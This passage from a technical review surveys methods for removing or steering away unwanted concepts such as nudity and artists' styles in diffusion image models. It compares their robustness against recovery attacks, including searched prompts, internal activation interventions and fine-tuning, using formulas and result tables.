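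Their own method, published in October 2026, uses the autoencoder only during preparation. They record the inputs to one cross-attention block and use the autoencoder to calculate what the block's output would be with the concept's features suppressed. They then train the block to produce that output without the autoencoder, and also train it on examples without the concept so that it leaves other images unchanged. The finished model does not need the autoencoder, so this is a form of concept removal rather than steering.

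With the new method, the target concept was absent from an average of 80 per cent of one-step SDXL-Turbo images, ranging from 95.9 per cent for Van Gogh's style to 45.6 per cent for parachutes. Across three sets of nudity prompts, two of them adversarial, the prompts' success rate was 30.6 per cent without a defence, 11.4 per cent with SAeUron and 8.6 per cent with the new method. The new method sometimes removed the whole person along with the nudity, which Xiahou and colleagues attribute partly to suppressing the concept without specifying a replacement.

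### Learning from pairs of pictures

Preference training also changes the weights, but it teaches the model by comparison. Developers collect pairs of pictures for the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe, and train the model to favour the safe one. A common version, direct preference optimisation, compares the model with a frozen copy of its original self. For each picture, let G be the copy's squared error in predicting the added noise minus the trained model's error. Training minimises

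−log σ(β [G(safe) − G(unsafe)])

where σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. Suppose the copy's error is 0.12 on both pictures, and the trained model's is 0.10 on the safe one and 0.15 on the unsafe one. Then G is 0.02 for the safe picture and −0.03 for the unsafe one, a difference of 0.05, and training tries to widen it. Only the difference counts, so a model can also improve its score by getting worse at both pictures, provided it gets worse faster at the unsafe one. This is one way in which preference training can reduce image quality.

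Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, compared steering with SafetyDPO, a preference-training method from 2024, on Stable Diffusion 1.5. SafetyDPO cut the unsafe rate from 42.2 to 13.7 per cent on I2P and from 58.3 to 24.0 per cent on T2VSafetyBench, a set of prompts written for video generators. Steering with Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting did about as well, with unsafe rates of 12.7 and 25.2 per cent, but SafetyDPO's pictures matched ordinary captions slightly better. SafetyDPO's largest proportional reduction, from 28.2 to 4.2 per cent, was on CoProv2, which is the least independent test because its prompts come from the same paper as SafetyDPO.

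### Conflicts between categories of harm

The standard text for Safe Latent Diffusion combines everything from theft to nudity into one direction. To see how much this weakens the defence, Xiang and colleagues steered away from different categories and measured the percentage of unsafe outputs on 500 sexual prompts.

| Category steered away from | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3 |
|---|---|---|
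| None | 67.2 | 51.0 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 7.8 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 50.2 |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 13.2 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 18.2 |

Steering Stable Diffusion 1.5 away from hate increased sexual content by five points, though with only 500 prompts, the rise could be partly chance. The directions for different harms can conflict, so moving away from one may move the output towards another. SAFREE produced a similar rise on the same prompts, but the rise almost disappeared with a more detailed list of terms and did not occur in Stable Diffusion 3.

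There is much stronger evidence that combining categories weakens protection. When the text named all seven categories, nearly half of the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 were still unsafe, compared with 3.2 per cent when it named only sexual content. The effect also appeared with SAFREE and in Stable Diffusion 3. An operator who keeps adding harms to the list may therefore get less protection against each. But steering away from one harm can also reduce another. Steering away from hate reduced the unsafe rate on violent prompts from 52.8 to 34.6 per cent.

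Xiang and colleagues address this by calculating a separate direction for each category at every step and steering away only from the one closest to the prompt's own direction. This lowered Safe Latent Diffusion's unsafe rate from 25.2 to 9.8 per cent on T2VSafetyBench and from 12.7 to 10.2 per cent on I2P. Having GPT-4o choose the category before generation was less reliable, as it helped on T2VSafetyBench but did worse than ordinary Safe Latent Diffusion on another set.

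Kil, Nam and colleagues point out in *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (November 2026) that even one category can be too broad, since "sexual content" covers naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses. Weak steering along one average direction may leave the unsafe content in place, and strong steering may also change harmless parts of the picture. Their method divides each category into smaller groups with example phrases and pictures. Once the image starts moving towards the category, the method uses attention maps to find which regions match which group. It then steers each matching region towards a safe counterpart, for example from "naked body" to "clothed person".

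A vision-language model classified the results and counted ruined or irrelevant pictures separately, because ordinary classifiers can misclassify them as safe. Its labels matched people's on 82.6 per cent of 328 pictures. On 151 adversarial nudity prompts, 97.4 per cent of the new method's pictures counted as safe or only partly unsafe, compared with 70.9 per cent for SAFREE and 67.5 per cent for Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting.

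The direct evidence for smaller groups is more modest. Across seven kinds of harm in I2P, Kil and colleagues' method averaged 73.6 per cent with separate groups and 67.6 per cent with each category merged into one direction. SAFREE reached 54.5 per cent, so most of the method's lead over SAFREE must come from its other parts.

### What the methods need at run time

| Method | Changes the weights? | Extra work for each picture |
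|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion | No | A third prediction at every step |
| Xiang and colleagues' version | No | One prediction per category at every step |
| SAFREE | No | Projection of the prompt and adjustment of image features |
| Example-based spatial guidance | No | Attention maps and predictions for each group of examples |
| SAeUron | No | A trained autoencoder inside the denoiser |
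| Concept Acupuncturist | Yes | None |
| Preference training | Yes | None |

Yoon and colleagues found that Safe Latent Diffusion and SAFREE each took just under 10 seconds to generate a picture, compared with about 7 seconds for a model with edited weights. On SDXL-Turbo, Xiahou and colleagues found that SAFREE added 14 per cent to the generation time and SAeUron added 73 per cent. Safe Latent Diffusion is also difficult to use with fast models, because its recommended warm-up is at least five steps and a fast model can finish the whole picture in four.

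Steering takes extra time, but it lets the operator of a hosted service change the list of unwanted content without retraining the model. It does not stop a user who downloads the model and wants unsafe pictures, because that user can leave out the steering code. Concept Acupuncturist and preference training still work after a download. A user would have to alter the weights to undo them, and Xiahou and colleagues do not claim to prevent that.

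## Removing a concept from the model's weights

Concept removal edits the weights of a finished model, so there is no filter or steering code to switch off and no need to train a new model on cleaner data. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set three requirements for the edit in *MACE*. If a developer removes aeroplanes, the model should not draw one when the prompt contains that word (efficacy) or "jet" (generality), and it should still draw birds and kites as well as it did before (specificity).

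Xie and colleagues distinguish concept removal from machine unlearning in the strict sense, which tries to remove the influence of particular training examples, for instance after a privacy request. Concept removal starts from a name, such as "nudity", because nobody could list all the pictures from which a model learned the concept.

### Training the model away from a name

Many later methods build on Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), which comes from *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023). The aim is a model that becomes less likely to produce a picture x the more clearly x shows the concept c:

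P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^h

P(x) is the probability that the original model produces x, P(c | x) is the probability that x shows the concept, and h sets the strength of the removal. Nobody has to build a classifier to estimate P(c | x), because Bayes' rule turns it into P(x | c) P(c) / P(x). Substituting this, taking logarithms and then taking the gradient (the direction of change in x that raises the probability fastest) gives

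∇log P_new(x) = ∇log P(x) − h [∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

P(c) drops out because it does not depend on the picture. At any given denoising step, a denoiser's noise prediction is proportional to this gradient, so predictions can take the gradients' place:

target = e(x) − h [e(x, c) − e(x)]

Here x is the noisy latent, e is the frozen original denoiser, e(x, c) is its prediction with the concept's name as the prompt, and e(x) is its prediction without a prompt. This is the guidance formula with a strength of −h.

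In the earlier example, the denoiser predicted 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. With h = 1, the target is 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. If the edited model learns to predict 0.10 for the name and still predicts 0.20 without it, guidance of 7.5 produces

0.20 + 7.5 × (0.10 − 0.20) = −0.55

where the original model produced 0.95. The user's own guidance setting now pushes the picture away from the concept.

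In each training step, the edited model, prompted with the concept's name, partly denoises a random latent. The frozen copy then predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the name and once without, and the software combines the two predictions into the target. The software then adjusts the edited model's weights to reduce the squared error between that model's prediction for the name and the target. Gandikota and colleagues used 1,000 steps with one latent each. They needed no pictures because the frozen model has already learned the concept.

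The result depends on which weights the training can change. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers, where the prompt enters, while ESD-u changes the rest of the denoiser. In tests on Van Gogh's style, ESD-x removed it from pictures whose prompts named him and barely affected other painters' styles, but ESD-u also removed traces of it from those styles. This wider effect is useful for removing nudity, since many prompts that lead to nude pictures never mention it. The researchers therefore recommend ESD-x for named styles and ESD-u for nudity.

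With h = 1, ESD-u reduced the number of I2P pictures in which a detector found exposed body parts from 796 to 134, or by 83 per cent. Stable Diffusion 2.0, which was trained on filtered data, produced 417. Raising h to 3 and 10 increased the reduction to 88 and 92 per cent, but a classifier's accuracy on pictures of ordinary objects fell by 14 and 34 per cent, compared with 7 per cent at h = 1. Some objects were hard to remove. After "church" was removed, the classifier still recognised a church in 54 per cent of the pictures, because the model had often left out the crosses but kept the building.

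In a test of ESD-x on the styles of modern artists, 13 people rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a picture was by the same artist as five real works. The average was 3.21 for the original model's imitations, 2.00 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 1.12 with ESD-x. Real works by the artists scored only 3.85, so the participants found styles hard to judge.

Gandikota and colleagues also claimed that users could not circumvent the removal even if they had the weights. This claim is too strong, because anyone with the weights can fine-tune them to bring the concept back, and researchers have since recovered removed concepts even without fine-tuning.

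### Calculating the new weights directly

A developer can also calculate new key and value matrices for the cross-attention layers without training. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced one such method, UCE, which takes less than a minute to apply.

The developer lists the concepts to remove, each with a substitute, and the concepts to preserve. Let c be the embedding of a removed concept, s the embedding of its substitute, p the embedding of a preserved concept and W₀ the original matrix. UCE finds the matrix W that minimises

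Σ ‖W c − W₀ s‖² + Σ ‖W p − W₀ p‖²

The first sum covers the removed concepts and is zero if each of them now gives the output that its substitute used to give. The second covers the preserved concepts and is zero if their outputs have not changed. At the minimum, the derivative with respect to W is zero:

Σ (W c − W₀ s) cᵀ + Σ (W p − W₀ p) pᵀ = 0

Moving the terms with W to one side and multiplying by the inverse of what W is multiplied by gives

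W = (Σ W₀ s cᵀ + Σ W₀ p pᵀ) (Σ c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

Suppose that each embedding has only two numbers and that W₀ is the identity matrix, which leaves every embedding unchanged. The developer wants to send (1, 0), a painter's name, to (0, 1), the word "art", and to preserve (0, 1). The products in the second bracket add up to the identity matrix, so the inverse has no effect, and the new weight matrix is the first bracket, with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). This matrix sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) unchanged.

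But it also unintentionally sends (0.8, 0.6), a concept on neither list, to (0, 1.4). Adding this concept to the list to preserve would not help, because it equals 0.8 times the removed concept plus 0.6 times the preserved one. Any matrix that moves the removed concept and leaves the preserved one alone must also move this mixture. Real embeddings have far more dimensions, which makes such overlaps smaller but does not rule them out.

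The example omits one part of UCE. The second bracket has no inverse if the listed embeddings do not cover every dimension, so UCE also preserves each axis of the embedding space. Suppose each axis in the example has a weight of 0.5, the regularisation setting that *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) uses for UCE. The new matrix then has the rows (0.33, 0) and (0.67, 1). The unlisted concept goes to (0.27, 1.13), closer to where it started, but the removal is less complete, because the painter's name goes to (0.33, 0.67) and keeps a third of its old direction.

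In tests on ten objects, UCE cut a classifier's recognition rate for the removed object from 78.2 to 2.6 per cent on average, while ESD-u cut it to 12.6 per cent. Recognition of the other objects averaged 79.8 per cent with UCE and 63.2 per cent with ESD-u. ESD-u removed more nudity, cutting detections on the I2P prompts by 64 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for UCE. The ESD paper reported a cut of 83 per cent for ESD-u on the same prompts, so these percentages evidently depend on details of the test.

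Gandikota and colleagues also took a list of 1,000 artists and removed increasing numbers of them from the model while preserving the rest. They measured how well pictures made from ordinary captions matched those captions, and how much the pictures as a set differed from real photographs.

| Artists removed | Match with captions (higher is better) | Fréchet inception distance (lower is better) |
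|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.32 | 14.49 |
| 10 | 31.48 | 15.56 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 |

Removing up to about 100 artists did little general damage to the model. But even when the researchers removed only ten, they had to explicitly preserve at least 500 others to leave the remaining styles almost unaffected.

The same equation can reduce stereotypes. The developer keeps "doctor" but adds some "male" and "female" to its target, generates test pictures and adjusts the amounts until the proportions of men and women are close to the desired ones. Across a standard list of professions, the average deviation from an even split between men and women fell from 0.67 to 0.22, where 0 is an even split and 1 means that everyone has the same gender. Gandikota and colleagues warn that correcting one attribute can skew another. In their test, 96 of 100 pictures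 of "a native american person" showed men, so a developer who added more Native Americans to a profession could also be adding more men.

### Removing a hundred concepts

Lu and colleagues designed MACE to remove up to 100 concepts at once. They noticed that the tokens around a concept's name also carry information about the concept, because the text encoder mixes information between tokens. When they replaced the embedding of "puppy" in "a photo of a puppy" with that of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy.

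MACE therefore first changes the key and value matrices, using an equation like UCE's, so that the other words in a prompt about an aeroplane produce the outputs they would have produced in a prompt about the sky. It does not target the word "airplane" itself at this stage.

MACE targets the word itself with a small fine-tuning called LoRA, done separately for each concept. LoRA writes the change to a matrix as the product of two thin matrices. A full change to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million numbers, but two thin matrices of 1,000 by 4 and 4 by 1,000 have only 8,000 in total. The original model generates eight pictures of the concept, other software marks where the concept appears in them, and training weakens the link between the word and those regions.

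This training concentrates on the later, less noisy steps. Early in image generation, a portrait of the actor Paul Walker could still become almost any face, so a change at that point might also affect portraits of other people called Paul.

Adding or averaging 100 of these LoRAs would make them interfere with one another. MACE instead calculates a single matrix that reproduces each LoRA's output for its own concept and leaves the outputs for preserved concepts unchanged. The user receives one set of weights with no separate part to delete. Some other removal methods leave their changes in an add-on module, and Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* that anyone who has the model can remove it.

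Lu and colleagues report that MACE outperformed earlier methods on objects, celebrities, explicit content and artistic styles. They also write that existing methods typically handle fewer than five concepts, but UCE had already removed 100 artists, so removing many concepts was not new in itself. MACE takes more compute than UCE because it requires a training run for every concept.

Requests for removal may also arrive one at a time, after a complaint from an artist or a court order. Lu and colleagues warn that repeated fine-tuning can make a model forget things it should keep. The amount of computation per request also varies widely between methods. In *Continual Concept Erasure*, UCE needs one calculation for each new request, ESD-x needs 200 training steps, and a method called CUIG-GradProj needs 1,000 steps for a style or 2,000 for other concepts.

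### Gradient ascent and task vectors

Gradient ascent changes the weights to increase the denoiser's error on pictures of the unwanted concept, whereas ordinary training changes them to reduce the error. If the error rises by 0.3 per unit increase in a certain weight and the step size is 0.1, ordinary training would lower that weight by 0.03 and gradient ascent would raise it by 0.03.

Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training, and the code needs little more than a change of sign. However, squared error has no maximum, so the procedure has no natural end point. The weights that help the model denoise naked bodies also help it denoise clothed ones, so the damage spreads unless the developer stops early or adds a term that keeps the error on other pictures low. Chatthee and colleagues raise a related objection to DUO, a method that removes concepts through preference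 training. They argue that making a denoiser less accurate on a concept can spoil the picture without changing what it shows.

A task vector is the difference between two versions of a model's weights. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the model on pictures of the unwanted concept, which makes the copy better at drawing it, and then subtracts the change from the original:

W_new = W₀ − k (W_tuned − W₀)

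If fine-tuning moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.58 and k is 1, the new weight is 0.42. The method takes one ordinary fine-tuning run, and the developer can try different values of k without further training. It assumes that if a change in one direction strengthens a concept, the opposite change weakens it by a similar amount. This is only approximately true in a neural network, and the approximation gets worse as k increases.

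In these basic forms, both methods need images of the concept to be removed. Images of churches are easy to find, but removing CSAM this way would mean training on images of abuse. ESD and UCE avoid this problem because they need only text.

### Training against recovery

An edit aimed at one word can miss others with similar meanings. *AEGIS* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 1.4's noise predictions before and after ESD removed "nudity". The predictions for "naked" also changed considerably, but those for "sexual" and "erotic" changed much less. Several methods therefore look for ways to bring the concept back during removal, and then block them.

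RECE does this with calculated edits. Kim and Qi describe it as combining UCE's closed-form editing with adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs designed to defeat it. RECE takes more work than a single UCE calculation because each newly found weakness needs another edit.

AdvUnlearn adds adversarial training to ESD. During training, it searches for a prompt that still produces the concept and uses that prompt in place of the plain name. A second term limits the side effects:

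Σ ‖e_new(x, r) − e(x, r)‖²

where r runs over prompts for things the model should keep. The search makes every part of the training more expensive, and the developer has to choose the prompts to keep.

*Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (2025) reports that AdvUnlearn resists attacks best when it edits the text encoder rather than the denoiser. Kim and Qi note that an edited text encoder can also protect other models that use the same encoder. But anyone who has downloaded Stable Diffusion v1 could undo such an edit by replacing the edited encoder with OpenAI's public one.

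STEREO alternates between searching for adversarial inputs and removing the concept again, so it needs more computation as the number of rounds grows. According to Chatthee and colleagues, the search makes the removal more robust, but the removal steps tend to damage closely related concepts. For example, a model may get worse at drawing Will Smith after Barack Obama is removed. Chatthee and colleagues treat the search as a separate component, which a developer could combine with a removal method that does less damage.

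ESD moves the model away from its prediction for the word "nudity", which may lie to one side of a group of related meanings. AEGIS instead learns an artificial embedding near the centre of that group and uses it in ESD's formula. This cut the success rate of one attack on ESD from 76 to 26 per cent.

The second part of AEGIS limits side effects without any example prompts. One update to the weights helps remove the concept, and another pulls the weights back towards their original values. If the two conflict, AEGIS deletes the part of the second that opposes the first. Suppose the removal update is (1, 0) and the restoring update is (−1, 1). The −1 would undo the removal, so AEGIS keeps only (0, 1). To save time, Li and colleagues improve the artificial embedding by one step in each round of training instead of recalculating it from scratch before every update.

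All four methods work mainly through the prompt or its embedding. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, argue that this can leave the visual ability intact, and they train on pairs of pictures instead. One picture in each pair shows the concept, and the other is an edited copy without it, such as the same person in the same pose but wearing clothes. The software adds noise to the first picture and trains the denoiser to turn it into the second. If the noisy latent is z, made from a share a of the first picture and a share b of noise, the target prediction is

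(z − a · z_edited) / b

Suppose one number in the latent is 1.0 for the nude picture, 0.5 for the clothed copy and 0.2 for the noise, with a = 0.8 and b = 0.6. Then z is 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.92, and the target is (0.92 − 0.8 × 0.5) / 0.6 ≈ 0.87. An ordinary denoiser should predict 0.2. The edited model learns to treat part of the nude picture as noise, so removing the noise leaves the clothed version. It learns this both with the prompt and without one.

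Xiang and colleagues used 109 pairs for nudity and 1,000 for Van Gogh's style, and trained for 1,000 steps in the style experiment. The method does not search for adversarial prompts, but someone has to make and check the pairs. Like gradient ascent, it needs pictures of the concept, so it is unsuitable for CSAM.

### What to put in the concept's place

UCE and MACE require the developer to choose a substitute. *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark for concept removal, describes ESD as replacing the concept with a blank prompt. ESD's formula does this when h is 0, but a positive h pushes the prediction past the blank prompt, away from the concept. The benchmark also covers FMN, which needs no substitute because it reduces the attention on the unwanted word towards zero.

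Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, tested whether the choice of target concept matters. They took 25 objects, five each of dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. They removed one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion, generated 500 pictures of each object, and used a classifier to check which objects the model could still draw.

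Removing the English springer, a breed of spaniel, with a blank prompt as the substitute made the model worse at drawing other dogs but left most other objects unaffected. The exceptions were the oboe and the bell cote (a small shelter for church bells), which the model drew worse whichever concept the researchers removed. The original model had drawn these two recognisably only about 60 per cent of the time. Removing one concept could also damage a second more than removing the second damaged the first.

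The researchers then compared substitutes. Synonyms caused the fewest side effects but were the least effective at removing the concept, since replacing "garbage truck" with "waste collection vehicle" changes very little. Unrelated concepts did about as much damage as a blank prompt. The best substitutes were closely related concepts that were not synonyms, such as a Clumber spaniel for the English springer or a moving van for the garbage truck. These require only a small change to the model but still remove the unwanted object.

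Choosing relatives by hand is slow when the list is long, so Bui and colleagues automated it. Their method looks for the substitute s that makes this sum as large as possible, while training changes the weights to make it as small as possible:

‖e_new(x, c) − e(x, s)‖² + λ ‖e_new(x, s) − e(x, s)‖²

The first term is small for a synonym, so maximising it rules synonyms out. The second term measures how much the edit has already changed the model's predictions for s, so it is largest for the concepts that the removal is damaging most. These tend to be closely related to the removed one. λ balances the two terms, and s can be a mixture of several concepts. Bui and colleagues report that this method preserved other concepts better than earlier methods.

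Their experiments with substitutes used objects, and it matters little if a user who asks for one kind of spaniel gets another. For a living painter, the most similar substitute may be another living painter, and requests for the first artist's style would then produce images in the second's. A broader substitute such as "art" avoids this but may cause more side effects. For real people there is often no neutral choice. Chatthee and colleagues point out that a developer could replace "Barack Obama" with "person", "African American" or "U.S. president", and that the best choice depends on how general the result should be.

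They leave that decision to the developer and limit how far the edit goes. Their method pushes the removed concept's keys and values away from the originals until the similarity falls below a set limit. It also requires the concept to keep at least a set proportion of its original similarity to the general term. If that proportion is 80 per cent, "nurse", which starts at 0.9 similarity to "professional", must stay at 0.72 or above, and "street performer", which starts at 0.4, must stay at 0.32 or above. A single minimum for both would be too loose for "nurse" or too strict for "street performer".

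### Newer models and released products

Most of these experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, a U-Net from 2022. *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words* (2025) calls ESD fundamentally incompatible with Stable Diffusion 3 because the newer model uses flow matching, the method based on straight paths between picture and noise. ESD's original training code may well fail there, but its central idea is subtracting one prediction from another, and steering methods already do something similar in Stable Diffusion 3. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) instead trains flow-matching models to maximise a reward for removing the concept, rather than to match a fixed target for their predictions.

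Chatthee and colleagues report that their method also works on FLUX, even though FLUX lacks separate cross-attention layers. Their main comparisons with other methods used Stable Diffusion 1.4. Kim and Qi point out more generally that developers have to redesign edits to the denoiser when its architecture changes. Edits to a text encoder avoid this only if the new model uses the same encoder.

ESD does not work on the autoregressive models that generate images inside some chat models, because they make no noise predictions for it to reverse. According to *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026), MACE does not work on them either, because it depends on denoising steps, but UCE works on any model with linear cross-attention projections. Designs like FLUX's do not meet this condition, so UCE must be adapted to work on them.

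The case for using removal in products comes mainly from researchers. The ESD team published its edited weights along with its code, and Lu and colleagues recommend that large providers remove concepts before releasing a new model. Neither shows that a developer has removed concepts from a commercial product. Stability AI's announcement of Stable Diffusion 2.0 describes filtered training data, and OpenAI's system cards for its image models describe refusals and filters. A developer could also use removal under another name, such as safety fine-tuning, so it may have removed concepts even if its model card never mentions concept removal.

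## Tests of concept removal and its side effects

Suppose a developer removes "church" from a model, then asks for a church and gets a town hall. The model may have lost the ability to draw churches, or it may still be able to draw them and no longer connect them with the word. The town hall fits both explanations. Diffusion models draw something coherent for almost any prompt, even a random string of letters, as Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, point out. (This is Kevin Lu. Shilin Lu led the work on MACE.)

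### Avoidance or destruction

Lu and colleagues describe two ways removal could work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit stops the word "church" from steering the model towards churches, but the model could still draw one if something else steered it there. In destruction-based removal, the word still steers the model towards churches, but the edit has made the model unlikely to draw one whatever the prompt, so it draws something similar instead.

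If a model only avoids a concept, the concept should return when the input changes, and the pictures that replace it should vary. If the edit has destroyed the concept, the concept should not return, and the model should keep producing the same substitute. When the researchers gradually strengthened each edit, gradient ascent and task vectors tended to produce one substitute, while both versions of ESD produced more varied pictures. This is only supporting evidence, because avoidance can sometimes lead to a consistent substitute too.

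Most of the evidence comes from attempts to bring the concept back. There are five kinds of test:

- Searched inputs: software looks for an input that makes the edited model produce the concept.
- Visual context: the edited model completes a picture that already contains part of the concept.
- Altered generation: testers change how denoising runs but not the prompt or the weights.
- Internal intervention: testers change the numbers passing between the denoiser's layers.
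- Further training: testers fine-tune the edited model and see whether the concept returns.

### Robustness and its price

Lu and colleagues ran the first three kinds of test on seven removal methods, with ten objects and three artistic styles. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the removed object. The last row instead gives the classifier's accuracy on pictures of things the researchers had not removed, where higher is better. The figures exclude styles.

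| Test | UCE | ESD-x | ESD-u | RECE | Task vector | Gradient ascent | STEREO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 4.4 | 3.6 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Searched embedding | 71.2 | 65.9 | 31.8 | 58.2 | 6.2 | 0.6 | 6.3 |
| Searched prompt | 26.8 | 21.0 | 16.6 | 7.2 | 10.3 | 6.5 | 3.7 |
| Picture with the centre masked | 69.1 | 69.1 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 66.8 | 61.7 | 63.8 |
| Picture begun by the original model, 5 of 50 steps | 42.7 | 37.8 | 32.5 | 36.5 | 2.4 | 1.1 | 3.2 |
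| The same, 10 of 50 steps | 62.1 | 54.8 | 36.9 | 45.4 | 6.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 |
| Extra noise during generation | 21.9 | 30.7 | 27.7 | 13.0 | 11.0 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Unrelated concepts | 75.0 | 71.3 | 70.4 | 71.7 | 60.4 | 52.2 | 52.8 |

All seven methods appear to work when tested with a plain prompt, but an embedding found by search brings the removed object back in 71.2 per cent of pictures for UCE and 65.9 per cent for ESD-x, compared with only 6.3 per cent for STEREO. Lu and colleagues therefore place UCE and ESD closer to avoidance and gradient ascent closer to destruction. Task vectors and STEREO don't fit neatly into either category.

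The more robust removal methods do more damage to unrelated concepts. Accuracy on those concepts is 75.0 per cent for UCE and 71.3 per cent for ESD-x, but 52.8 per cent for STEREO. The unedited model scored 78.0 per cent on the same ten objects in another part of the study, so UCE lowered accuracy by about 3 points and STEREO by about 25. An edit that changes whatever helps the model draw a concept, and not just its response to the concept's name, will also affect other things that depend on the same weights.

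General damage could also make a method look more thorough than it is, since a model that draws everything worse will produce fewer recognisable churches in a recovery test. But this damage can't explain most of the difference, because gradient ascent reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated objects by about a third, while recovery with a searched embedding was almost zero.

The trade-off between removing a concept thoroughly and preserving unrelated ones varies by method, so a developer who compared several could avoid some of the damage. When tested with a searched embedding, ESD-u allowed less than half as much recovery as ESD-x and lost only 0.9 points on unrelated concepts. Task vectors matched STEREO on the same test and scored 7.6 points higher on unrelated concepts, although they did worse against searched prompts and extra noise.

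### Where STEREO does worse

STEREO trains a model to resist adversarial inputs, so tests that search for such inputs resemble its training. It is less effective when the edited model finishes a picture that the original model started. The object appears in 3.2 per cent of pictures after five steps by the original model and in 21.2 per cent after ten. With gradient ascent, the figure after ten steps is only 3.2 per cent, so the unfinished picture alone does not force the object to appear. The model edited with STEREO evidently can still help to produce it.

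The 63.8 per cent for masked pictures looks much worse but is less informative. The mask hid only about a fifth of each picture, and the classifier judged the whole picture, so it could often recognise the object from the part the model had not drawn. A separate measure compared only the masked area with the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9, task vectors 25.9 and STEREO 22.7, the lowest of all. The model edited with task vectors still filled in recognisable parts of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*.

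The test with extra noise makes a removed concept easier to find, because the researchers made 24 pictures per prompt and kept the one that best matched the concept. In some cases, it brought back a church from models edited with gradient ascent or STEREO when both searches had failed. Searching for an embedding was the strongest test overall, but a developer who used only that test would have passed those models.

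### Restoring a concept from inside the model

Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, tested concept removal by intervening on the edited model's internal activations. Their method, SAE-Audit, uses sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into separate features. It compares the original and edited models to find features that respond less strongly to the concept after editing. It then restores part of that response while the edited model generates a picture, without changing the prompt or the weights.

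The study covered six removal methods and 13 concepts, which makes 78 pairs of method and concept. Eleven pairs were excluded because they had too few usable test cases. A pair counted as recovered if a detector found the concept at least 20 percentage points more often than after a similar intervention with random features, and a statistical test confirmed the difference. Of the remaining 67 pairs, 40 met this standard.

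| Kind of concept | Pairs recovered | Selected features (%) | Broad direction (%) | Random features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 21 of 23 | 68 | 20 | 4 |
| Nudity | 5 of 5 | 66 | 18 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 9 of 20 | 17 | 4 | 1 |
| Artistic styles | 5 of 19 | 24 | 37 | 1 |

The last three columns show how often the detector found the concept. The "broad direction" adds the average difference between pictures with and without the concept, without selecting features. It brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner where the selected features mostly failed. The low count for styles therefore reflects the limits of the selected features more than whether the styles are gone. All five cases of a recovered style were Seurat's, and the detector could confuse his style with pointillism in general.

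Shi and colleagues rightly call these results exploratory. They had seen some test results before settling on the method, and they tried two ways of choosing where to intervene on each pair, counting the pair if either worked. One way alone recovered 37 pairs and the other 22. When they fixed the method in advance and made new pictures of cats with a UCE-edited model, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48, compared with none of 48 with random features. The rate in the exploratory test had been 76 per cent. Three human raters were more generous than the detector, finding a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 sampled pictures, compared with 1 of 20 for random features.

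Some detections were also poor recoveries of the removed concept. These pictures included cat fur without a cat, and bicycle frames that had crowded out the person in the prompt.

Even a perfect image of a cat would not show whether the edited model had kept its knowledge of cats, because the intervention supplies information about cats from the original model. The edited model may have kept that knowledge and needed only the signal to activate it, or it may have lost the knowledge and built the cat from the supplied information. The second explanation is harder to dismiss because the signal could produce the concept even when the prompt did not mention it. Testing random features rules out the idea that any disturbance would bring the concept back, but random features carry no information about cats. A better comparison would apply the same signal to a model that had never learned the concept.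 If that model also produced cats, recovery in the edited model would be weak evidence of what the edit had left behind.

The same doubt applies to tests in which the original model starts the picture and the edited model finishes it. Searched prompts and extra noise supply much less information about the concept, so recovery in those tests is better evidence that the edited model still contains it.

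### Reversal by light fine-tuning

Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, took models from which ESD or UCE had removed ten objects and fine-tuned them in two ways. One reverses ESD's objective, and the other trains the model on a few pictures of the object. The table gives a classifier's average recognition rate in per cent.

| Removal method | Original model | After removal | After reversed training | After training on pictures |
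|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 76.7 | 47.0 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 48.8 | 58.3 |

ESD had almost eliminated the objects, and reversed training brought them back to slightly above their original level. UCE's results varied more. After reversed training, French horns returned in 99 per cent of pictures, but tench, a kind of fish, returned in fewer than 5 per cent. Golf balls had survived UCE in 68.5 per cent of pictures, and training on pictures then lowered that to 15 per cent, so fine-tuning can evidently damage a concept as well as restore it.

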